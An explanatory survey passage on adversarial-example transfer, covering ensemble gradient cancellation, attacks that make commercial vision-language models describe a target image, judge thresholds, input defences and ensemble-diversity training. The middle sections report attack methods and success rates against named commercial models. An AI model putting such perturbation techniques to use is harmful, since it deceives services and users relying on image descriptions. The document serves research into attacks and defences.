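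### Why averaged gradients cancel

Averaging becomes less effective as ensembles grow. Chuan Liu and colleagues ran the momentum attack on ensembles of up to 30 networks and found that the average gradient shrank towards zero as they added networks. They conjecture that the gradients of ordinary networks point in nearly random directions and so cancel out.

This fits the near-right angles between networks' gradients measured in 2017. If T gradients have length 1 and are all at right angles to each other, their average has length 1/√T. A step along that average lowers each surrogate's loss half as fast as an equal step along the surrogate's own gradient when there are four networks, and an eighth as fast when there are 64. The shorter length does not affect an attack that uses only the gradient's sign, but the direction becomes less effective at lowering each network's loss as more networks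 are added.

The paper's claim that the optimisation eventually stops completely is too strong, because the momentum attack's success still rose with more surrogates. The attack was less successful than methods that reduce the variation between gradients or favour directions on which the surrogates agree, and only those methods followed the logarithmic line.

Gradients conflict even within a single network. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) compared a vision transformer's gradients for overlapping crops of one image, in the area the crops shared. (LVLM stands for large vision-language model, and the first author, Xiaohan Zhao, is not the Zhao of the 2020 paper.) The cosine similarity between the gradients fell below 0.1 when the crops overlapped by less than 80%. A vision transformer divides its input into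 a fixed grid of square patches, so even a small shift changes which pixels each patch contains. Averaging over several crops and using steadier targets for the attack raised the similarity between successive gradients from near zero to about 0.2.

Some cancellation is therefore useful, because averaging removes what is specific to one crop or network and keeps what they share. If every pair of unit-length gradients has a cosine of 0.02, their average has a length of at least about 0.14, however many networks contribute. This shared part is the most likely to work on a network outside the ensemble.

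### From classifiers to models that describe images

A multimodal model such as GPT-4o produces free text, so an attacker cannot pick a target from a fixed list of labels. Most attacks instead choose a target image and try to make the model describe its content when shown a different photograph. The surrogates are image encoders, such as the one in CLIP, which turn a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. The attacker alters the photograph until the surrogates' embeddings of it resemble their embeddings of the target image.

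Chuan Liu and colleagues used 12 such encoders against six commercial models, with the same five targets. A GPT-4 model judged whether each description mentioned the target. The averages in the table give each target equal weight.

| Victim | Limit of 8: average | Limit of 16: average | Limit of 16: lowest and highest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% | 86% | 52%, 99% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 86% | 55%, 99% |
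| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38% | 73% | 42%, 91% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32% | 78% | 50%, 92% |
| Hunyuan | 47% | 84% | 53%, 95% |
| Qwen-VL Plus | 58% | 86% | 54%, 98% |

At the larger limit, the success rate on GPT-4o was over 90% for cats, ships and birds, 89% for deer and only 52% for cars, the hardest target for every model. The abstract's claim of over 90% on GPT-4o therefore doesn't hold for every target. Even the lowest rates are well above the 18% that the 2017 ensemble achieved on Clarifai with larger changes, although the two tests count success differently.

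### GPT-5 and later models

These victim models date from 2024, and companies have since replaced them. Two papers from 2026 test newer models. Xiaohan Zhao and colleagues improve an earlier attack, M-Attack, by averaging over crops and using several related target images. Their main version uses four CLIP-type encoders.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, use eight encoders and guidance from an open model, Qwen3-VL. They cover parts of a photograph, see how Qwen3-VL's description changes, and concentrate the perturbation on the parts that change it most. A second version of their attack gets this guidance from the victim model, so it doesn't rely purely on transfer.

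Both papers use an L-infinity limit of 16 and 100 pairs of source and target images in their main tests. The table only gives pure-transfer results.

| Victim | Paper | M-Attack | Paper's own attack | Own attack, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | 96% | 93% | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | 81% | 81% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | 9% | 64% | – |
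| GPT-6 Astra | Xiaohan Zhao and colleagues | 40% | 60% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Xiaohan Zhao and colleagues | 40% | 61% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Xiaohan Zhao and colleagues | 24% | 76% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Xiaohan Zhao and colleagues | 85% | 97% | – |
| Grok 4.7 | Xiaohan Zhao and colleagues | 95% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Xiaohan Zhao and colleagues | 88% | 95% | 88% |

Adding two encoders of other kinds raised Xiaohan Zhao and colleagues' rates to 73% on GPT-6 Astra, 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 83% on GPT-6 Luna. None of the three papers tests Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 or Gemini 4 Argon, so their results provide little evidence about those models.

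Newer models aren't consistently harder to fool. M-Attack's success rate fell from 96% on GPT-5 to 40% on GPT-6 Astra, but rose from 9% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Some of these differences may come from the papers' different target images and judges. Reasoning didn't protect the models much either. The improved attack succeeded on 96% to 100% of images against GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort, and on 98% against o3. o3 sometimes detected suspicious patches and zoomed in on them, but still described something close to the target image.

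Small differences in the table mean little, since a rate of 64% on 100 images has a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 73%. Results for what appears to be the same setting also vary within the paper by Xiaohan Zhao and colleagues. The rate for GPT-6 Luna is 76% in the main comparison and 58% in the test of different limits, while the rates for GPT-6 Astra are 60% and 68%. The figures based on 1,000 pairs are more reliable.

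Success also depends heavily on the size of the change. With a limit of 8, the improved M-Attack succeeded 44% of the time on GPT-6 Astra, 69% on Gemini 3.8 Flash and 98% on Grok 4.7. With a limit of 4, those rates fell to 13%, 20% and 57%. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, even the attack that queries the victim fell from 70% with a limit of 16 to 5% with a limit of 8.

People can sometimes see changes made within a limit of 16. When Xiaohan Zhao and colleagues asked people to sort altered photographs from clean ones, the participants identified 42% of the altered ones and mistook 2% of the clean ones for altered. At a limit of 8, these figures were 27% and 7%.

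### What the judge counts as success

These papers usually use another language model to judge whether a description fits the target, which is harder to check than a match among ImageNet's 1,000 labels.

Chuan Liu and colleagues used two tests. An image passes the stricter test if its description states that the target is present and does not mention noise, poor quality or modification. It passes the looser test if the description mentions the target at all. For example, "a grainy picture with cat-like shapes" could pass the looser test but fail the stricter one. The claim of over 90% is based on the looser test. They report results for the stricter test only at a limit of 8, where the rates were above 30% for most targets and about 10 percentage points lower than on the looser test.

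In the two 2026 papers, the judge compares the victim's descriptions of the altered image and the target image, and rates their similarity from 0 to 1. A rating of 0.3 is enough for success. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy show how much depends on that number, using the version of their attack that queries the victim:

| Victim | Threshold 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 69% | 45% | 28% |
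| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85% | 59% | 40% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 31% | 11% | 7% |

Three people who didn't know the judge's decisions read 300 descriptions, and their majority verdict agreed with the judge's on 93.7% of them. They counted 77.7% as successes, compared with the judge's 79.3%. This supports the low threshold, since people also accepted these descriptions as broadly matching the target, even if many details were missing.

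GPT-5's descriptions under the pure-transfer attack often left out much of the target image. They contained at least one of three keywords for the image in 88% of cases, at least two in 35% and all three in 19%. The choice of measure can also change which attack looks better. The judge's scores for M-Attack and the newer attack on GPT-5 differed by only three points, but M-Attack's images produced at least two keywords in 63% of cases.

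The loosest measures also have a higher baseline. Xiaohan Zhao and colleagues ran AttackVLM, an early attack with a single surrogate, at a limit of 4. Its success rate under the judge was only 0% to 2%, but 12% to 14% of the descriptions still passed the loosest keyword test. Most of these were probably chance matches, so a keyword rate of 20% would be much weaker evidence of transfer than a matching rate of 20% on ImageNet.

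These differences make it risky to compare success rates across papers. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy got 6% on GPT-5 with SSA-CWA, the method that had averaged 86% on GPT-4o. They used a different ensemble and victim model, and they counted an attack as successful only if the model's description of the image resembled descriptions of a particular picture. The earlier test only required the description to mention a cat or a ship.

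### Common input defences

A service can slightly alter every image before passing it to its model, to try to destroy any adversarial perturbation. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested this on 50 images, so each image counts for two percentage points in their results.

| Treatment before the model sees the image | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 94% |
| JPEG compression, three quality levels | 90–94% | 90–96% |
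| Resizing, two sizes | 90–92% | 94–96% |
| Gaussian noise | 68% | 68% |
| Median filter | 78% | 64% |
| Averaging neighbouring pixels | 62% | 56% |

Compression and resizing made almost no difference. Noise and smoothing stopped more of the altered images, but most still worked. The pair also uploaded 100 altered images by hand to the companies' ordinary websites and report a success rate of 92%. The same attack averaged 79% in their main test, and the difference may be due to how they selected the images.

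DiffPure, a stronger defence, adds noise to a picture and then uses an image-generating model to remove it. Against a mild setting, the attack by Xiaohan Zhao and colleagues still succeeded on 72% of images with GPT-4o, 56% with Gemini 2.5 and 20% with Claude 3.7. Against a strong setting, the rates were 6% to 8%, but the defence then comes close to drawing a new picture, which could remove details the model needs. In both papers, the attackers did not account for the defence when they made the images. An attacker who did could probably do better.

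Larger ensembles also helped against defended classifiers. Chuan Liu and colleagues report that adding surrogates raised success by more than 30 points against DiffPure, more than 70 against the denoiser that won the 2017 contest, and more than 20 against two adversarially trained networks. Both networks had trained on single-step attacks, which offers less protection than training on iterative ones. This may explain why success rates against an adversarially trained network were near zero in the 2026 benchmark.

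### Why the images reach systems of unknown design

A commercial model might contain a public encoder or a close variant of one, so an attack on that encoder would be close to a white-box attack on the part of the system that processes images. The encoders may instead differ but have learned from many of the same web pictures, or any good image model may come to rely on similar features, whatever its design and data. None of the three papers establishes which encoders or training pictures the commercial models use, but some of their comparisons help narrow down the possibilities.

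Xiaohan Zhao and colleagues used pairs of surrogate models to make adversarial examples and tested them on three older commercial models. CLIP-type encoders learn from captioned images, while DINOv2 encoders learn from images alone.

| Pair of surrogates | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, patches of 14 pixels | 91% | 81% | 5% |
| CLIP type, 14 pixels | 94% | 92% | 6% |
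| CLIP type, 16 pixels | 96% | 91% | 16% |
| CLIP type, 32 pixels | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The DINOv2 results show that transfer to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't require a surrogate trained on captions. This is evidence against the simplest shared-encoder explanation, that the attack works only because the victim contains a copy of one of the surrogates. The victim could still contain a public encoder such as CLIP, because images made on DINOv2 also transfer to CLIP to some extent.

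The results for Claude 3.7 are evidence that overlapping training data isn't enough for attacks to transfer well. The 16-pixel-patch and 32-pixel-patch pairs both combine an encoder trained by OpenAI with one trained on LAION, a public collection of web pictures. Yet the success rate on Claude 3.7 is 16% for the 16-pixel pair and 70% for the 32-pixel pair. Claude 3.7 may divide or resize pictures in a way that favours the larger patches.

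A comparison between open encoders supports the same conclusion. The victim was OpenAI's encoder with 32-pixel patches. Altered images had an average similarity to their target images of 0.58 when the surrogate was the LAION encoder with the same patch size, but only 0.37 when it was OpenAI's own encoder with 16-pixel patches. A similar design therefore mattered more here than a common source of training data. But both training sets come from the web and may overlap, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if the encoders were trained on entirely separate images.

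Using a surrogate encoder from the victim's model family doesn't guarantee a high success rate. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy included an InternVL encoder among their surrogates, but their attack succeeded on 73% of images against the open model InternVL3-8B, compared with 93% against GPT-5. A smaller model may describe images more vaguely, which would lower the attack's measured success rate regardless of the encoder.

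There is some direct evidence for common features. The perturbations Chuan Liu and colleagues print look more like the target as the ensemble grows. When they raised the limit to 64, the altered images showed cat fur, tyres, antlers and feathers. Xiaohan Zhao and colleagues replaced the source photographs with chest X-rays, and GPT-4o still described the target for 97% of them and Claude 3.7 for 83%. The perturbation seems to carry enough evidence of the target to work on very different pictures, as Ilyas and colleagues' account would predict.

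If that evidence is partly visible, a model that mentions a cat isn't simply making a mistake. People in the study by Xiaohan Zhao and colleagues judged only whether a picture had been altered, so how often they would also have seen the target in it is unknown.

The papers' results can't show whether GPT-5 contains a relative of a public encoder or learned similar features independently. Distinguishing between these would require testing victim models with known encoders, trained on images that the surrogates had never seen. An explanation based on shared features also has to account for why other image attacks, which try to make a multimodal model obey harmful requests, fail to transfer between such models.

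## Attacks that do not transfer

The attacks described so far change only the input. A researcher with full access to a network can also change its internal representation, the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that changes to the input can transfer between networks, but changes to the internal representation don't unless the two networks' representations align. They offer the same explanation for why some image attacks on multimodal models failed to transfer. However, attacks that change how such a model describes a picture do work on commercial systems.

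### Two networks that compute the same function

The argument starts with two networks that give identical scores for every input:

- **First network:** f(x) = w · φ(x)
- **Second network:** f(x) = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x))

Here φ(x) is the internal representation, a list of H numbers, w holds the weights that combine them into a score, and Q is any invertible matrix. The second network stores the representation in different coordinates, with weights adjusted to match, so Q and its inverse cancel.

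An input perturbation r changes both scores to w · φ(x + r), so it transfers perfectly. If an attacker instead adds δ to the representation, the first score changes by w · δ and the second by w · (Qδ). The effect is the same only if

w · (Qδ) = w · δ

Gupta and colleagues treat this as equivalent to wᵀQ = wᵀ, but that stronger condition is necessary only if every possible δ must transfer.

Suppose φ(x) = (3, 1) and w = (1, 0), so the score is 3. If Q is a quarter turn, the second network has the representation (1, −3) and the weights (0, −1), and its score is also 3. Adding δ = (−2, 0) to both representations lowers the first network's score to 1. The second network's representation becomes (−1, −3), but its score is still 3.

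For a given L2 budget, the internal change with the largest effect on the first network points along w. The share of this effect that carries over to the second network is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. For a random rotation, this cosine is negative half the time, and the perturbation then moves the second score the wrong way. The cosine's average absolute value is about √(2/(πH)), or 3.5% for H = 512 and 1.2% for H = 4,096.

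This average falls as the inverse square root of H, although Gupta and colleagues describe the decline as exponential. The chance of a large share does fall exponentially. For H = 512, their bound puts the chance of a share of 20% or more, in either direction, below 1 in 13,000.

The two networks in the proof compute the same function, so every adversarial input for one works on the other. The internal attack fails to transfer only because δ is expressed in the first network's coordinates. An attacker who knew Q could add Q⁻¹δ to the second representation and get the full effect.

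The half of the proof about input attacks assumes that the networks agree on altered images as well as ordinary ones. Separately trained networks may disagree on altered images, and Nakkiran's targeted examples show that input perturbations that work on one network can almost always fail on another. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a random rotation.

### Ten networks with different random seeds

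Gupta and colleagues tested the idea on real classifiers by training ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The networks differed only in random seed, and each reached about 95% accuracy. The researchers then used 1, 3, 5 or 7 networks as surrogates and looked for a single perturbation that would make the surrogates give 20 images of one class the same target label. They added the perturbation either to the pixels or to the output of layer 1, 5, 7 or 9.

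The input perturbations worked about as often on the other networks as on the surrogates, or slightly less often. The internal ones worked on the surrogates but rarely elsewhere, though those added at layer 1 sometimes transferred. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the networks' representations may not yet have diverged much in the first layer. The internal perturbations may also fail to transfer partly because the networks use different coordinates, as in the proof. Two networks can learn similar filters but store them in a different order, so adding the same numbers to both would change different features.

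Using more surrogates brought no clear benefit. In 2017, by contrast, using four surrogates instead of one had raised matching rates sharply.

The simplest explanation is that the 2025 test left little room for improvement. The single-surrogate attack of Liu and colleagues always worked on the surrogate but almost never elsewhere, whereas the ResNet-18 attack had almost no such gap to close. Several features of the design probably made transfer easy:

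- **Similar networks.** The surrogates and victims had the same design and training images, whereas Liu and colleagues used three kinds of network.
- **Fewer labels.** CIFAR-10 has far fewer competing labels than ImageNet to get in the way.
- **A shared perturbation.** A change that must work on 20 images can't depend on how one network behaves near a single image. It may therefore avoid some of the overfitting that an ensemble is meant to prevent.
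- **Large changes.** The L-infinity limits ran from 0.25 to 1, but the paper doesn't state the scale. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest limit allows a change of 64 out of 255 and the largest allows any image at all. If the researchers standardised the pixels first, as is common, the limits correspond to roughly 16 and 63. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is about 8.

Extra surrogates may also help little when they are so similar. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) reports that more diverse surrogates improve transfer, and Wang and colleagues likewise conclude that carefully controlled diversity can help. With only 20 images, each success changes the success rate by five percentage points, so a small gain would be hard to detect. The result therefore doesn't contradict the 2017 finding, which concerned networks of different designs and a much harder task. Repeating the ResNet-18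 test with smaller changes and a mixture of designs would show which difference matters most.

### Training networks to have different weaknesses

Tramèr and colleagues had constructed an artificial task on which two accurate models didn't share adversarial examples. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, tried to produce such models on CIFAR-10 by training several networks together. Their method builds on the idea that networks are vulnerable to the same attacks because they learn the same non-robust features:

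1. Train several ResNet-20 networks in the ordinary way.
2. Choose two training images at random, such as a ship and a cat, and choose a layer.
3. Alter the ship slightly until that layer of the first network responds as it does to the cat.
4. Train the other networks to label the altered image "ship".
5. Do the same with each network in turn, and repeat with new images.

In symbols, the altered image x′_j is the image within ε of x_s that brings network j's layer closest to its response to x. Network i then learns to minimise

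the sum of loss_i(x′_j, y_s) over every other network j

where x_s is the ship and y_s its label. Yang and colleagues first considered maximising the loss for "cat" instead, but that loss has no upper limit, so training could diverge. Each network may still use non-robust features, as long as they differ from those of the others. Ordinary adversarial training, by contrast, computes attacks on the network being trained and so discourages it from using such features at all.

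Only 3% to 6% of the untargeted examples that fooled one network also fooled another, with three networks and an L-infinity limit of 0.03 (about 8 on the 0 to 255 scale). With ADP, an earlier method that diversifies the networks' outputs, 60% to 70% transferred. This suggests that networks with the same design and data can have largely separate weaknesses.

The separation was less reliable in larger ensembles. When Yang and colleagues trained five networks with an ε of 0.07, 79% of the examples made on one network fooled one of the others. They used an ε of 0.05 for their main tests with five and eight networks.

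They also attacked whole ensembles, which average their networks' probabilities to get an answer. For the two transfer tests, they made 30 altered versions of each image and counted the image as correct only if the ensemble classified all 30 correctly. The table shows accuracy for ensembles of eight networks, with attacks limited to 0.03. GAL is an earlier method that pushes the networks' gradients in different directions.

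| Training | Ordinary images | Attack made on ordinary ensembles | Attack made on ensembles trained the same way | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GAL | 92.4% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 0.9% |
| DVERGE | 91.1% | 65.0% | 32.0% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 74.9% | – | 48.9% |
| DVERGE and adversarial training | 85.0% | 76.8% | – | 40.8% |

DVERGE lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about 3 percentage points, compared with 15 for adversarial training. But training three networks took almost as long with DVERGE (10.5 hours) as with adversarial training (11.5 hours), while ordinary training took 1 hour.

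DVERGE's accuracy under attack fell from 65% to 32% when the attacker trained separate DVERGE ensembles as surrogates instead of using ordinary ones. So although the method makes networks within an ensemble differ from one another, separately trained ensembles still share many weaknesses. With larger changes to the input, up to a limit of 0.07, even attacks made on ordinary ensembles overcame most of the protection and reduced DVERGE's accuracy to 11.2%.

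Some of the improvement may come from each network being harder to fool on its own. Yang and colleagues found that altering images to match responses in early layers made each network more resistant to attacks aimed at it, while matching responses in late layers reduced transfer between networks more. Choosing a layer at random gave some of both benefits.

### Gradients at right angles are not enough

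GAL's weak results fit the earlier finding that adversarial examples can transfer between ImageNet networks whose gradients are nearly perpendicular. *TRS* (2021) explains this mathematically. Perpendicular gradients limit transfer only if they also change slowly as the input changes, a property the paper calls smoothness.

The paper proves an upper bound on the probability that a targeted example works on both networks:

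probability ≤ (ξ_F + ξ_G) / ( ℓ_min − εB·(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε² )

- **ξ_F and ξ_G** are the two networks' average losses on ordinary images.
- **ℓ_min** is the smallest loss that either network has for the target label on any unaltered input.
- **ε** is the L2 budget, and **B** is the greatest length of any gradient.
- **S** is the highest cosine between the two networks' loss gradients for the same input and label.
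- **β** limits how fast a gradient can change as the input moves. A smaller β means a smoother network.

The bound holds only when the denominator is positive. The square root appears because a perturbation can't follow two gradients that are at right angles. It does best at 45 degrees to each, where its cosine with each gradient is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

Suppose both average losses are 0.05, ℓ_min is 5, B is 1 and β is 0.2. With ε = 1, the bound is 3.6% if the gradients are identical and 3.2% if they are perpendicular, so similarity hardly matters. With ε = 2, the bounds are 50% and 13%. If β doubles to 0.4, the denominator falls just below zero, and the bound gives no guarantee even for perpendicular gradients. Smoothness therefore matters more as the perturbation grows, because its term contains ε squared.

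Taken literally, the bound provides little information about real networks. ℓ_min covers every input, including genuine images of the target label, for which an accurate network's loss is close to zero, so the denominator is negative. The formula is more useful as a guide to what training should reduce than for predicting matching rates. A companion lower bound also rises with gradient similarity.

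The training method based on this result adds two penalties to the usual loss for each pair of networks:

λ_a · |cosine of the two gradients| + λ_b · (largest sum of the two gradient lengths near x)

The first penalty uses the absolute value because a cosine of −1 would also be undesirable, since any small change that helped one network would then harm the other. The second penalty finds the point near each training image where the gradients are longest and shortens them there. It doesn't penalise β directly, but the paper argues that shorter gradients make a network smoother.

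In a white-box test on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 0.01, an ensemble trained with only the cosine penalty had 0% accuracy. Adding a penalty on gradient length at the training images raised this to 15.7%, and penalising the gradient length at the steepest point near each image raised it to 50.5%. DVERGE reached 37.1%. *TRS* reports that only its own method and DVERGE produced low transfer between the networks in an ensemble, and calls the loss of ordinary accuracy negligible.

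Short gradients also make a single network harder to fool, so low transfer could mean that the networks have fewer weaknesses, not different ones. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) tested ensembles of three ResNet-20s trained with DVERGE and with TRS, and found that none of the individual networks was robust, although attacks transferred poorly between them. Their weaknesses therefore seem to be largely different.

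Combining networks with different weaknesses doesn't protect every kind of ensemble. The same paper studied randomised ensembles, which pick one network at random to classify each image. In an ensemble of three, an image that fools only one network still causes an error a third of the time. ARC, an attack designed for randomised ensembles, lowered their accuracy much more than a standard gradient attack did, especially when the networks were trained with DVERGE or TRS. Tests with the standard attack had therefore made these ensembles look safer than they were.

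### Training on other networks' adversarial examples

An older defence, introduced in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), uses transfer to protect a single network. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes how the defender first trains several other networks, makes single-step adversarial examples on each, and adds them to the new network's training images. Because single-step examples transfer well, training on them should make the new network harder to fool. The other networks stay fixed while the new one trains, whereas DVERGE trains all its networks together.

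According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), this method requires less computation per batch than standard adversarial training, but the resulting network is slightly less accurate and takes longer to train. An attack that takes a random step before the gradient step still succeeds against this network.

Newer transfer attacks also fool networks trained on single-step adversarial examples from other networks. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025) used two undefended Inception networks as surrogates. Four versions of its attack had success rates of 75% to 93% on three networks that, judging by their names, are public models trained with this defence. The results show that the defence leaves weaknesses that undefended surrogates can reveal. The success rates probably count any wrong label, though, so they don't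 measure how often a chosen label would transfer.

*Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) still calls adversarial training the de facto standard defence, but warns that a network can overfit to the kind of perturbation it was trained on. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) found that training deepfake detectors with more attacks and more surrogates made them more robust, including against attacks not used in training. The gains were uneven, and a wider range of surrogates couldn't fully make up for differences between the training and test images.
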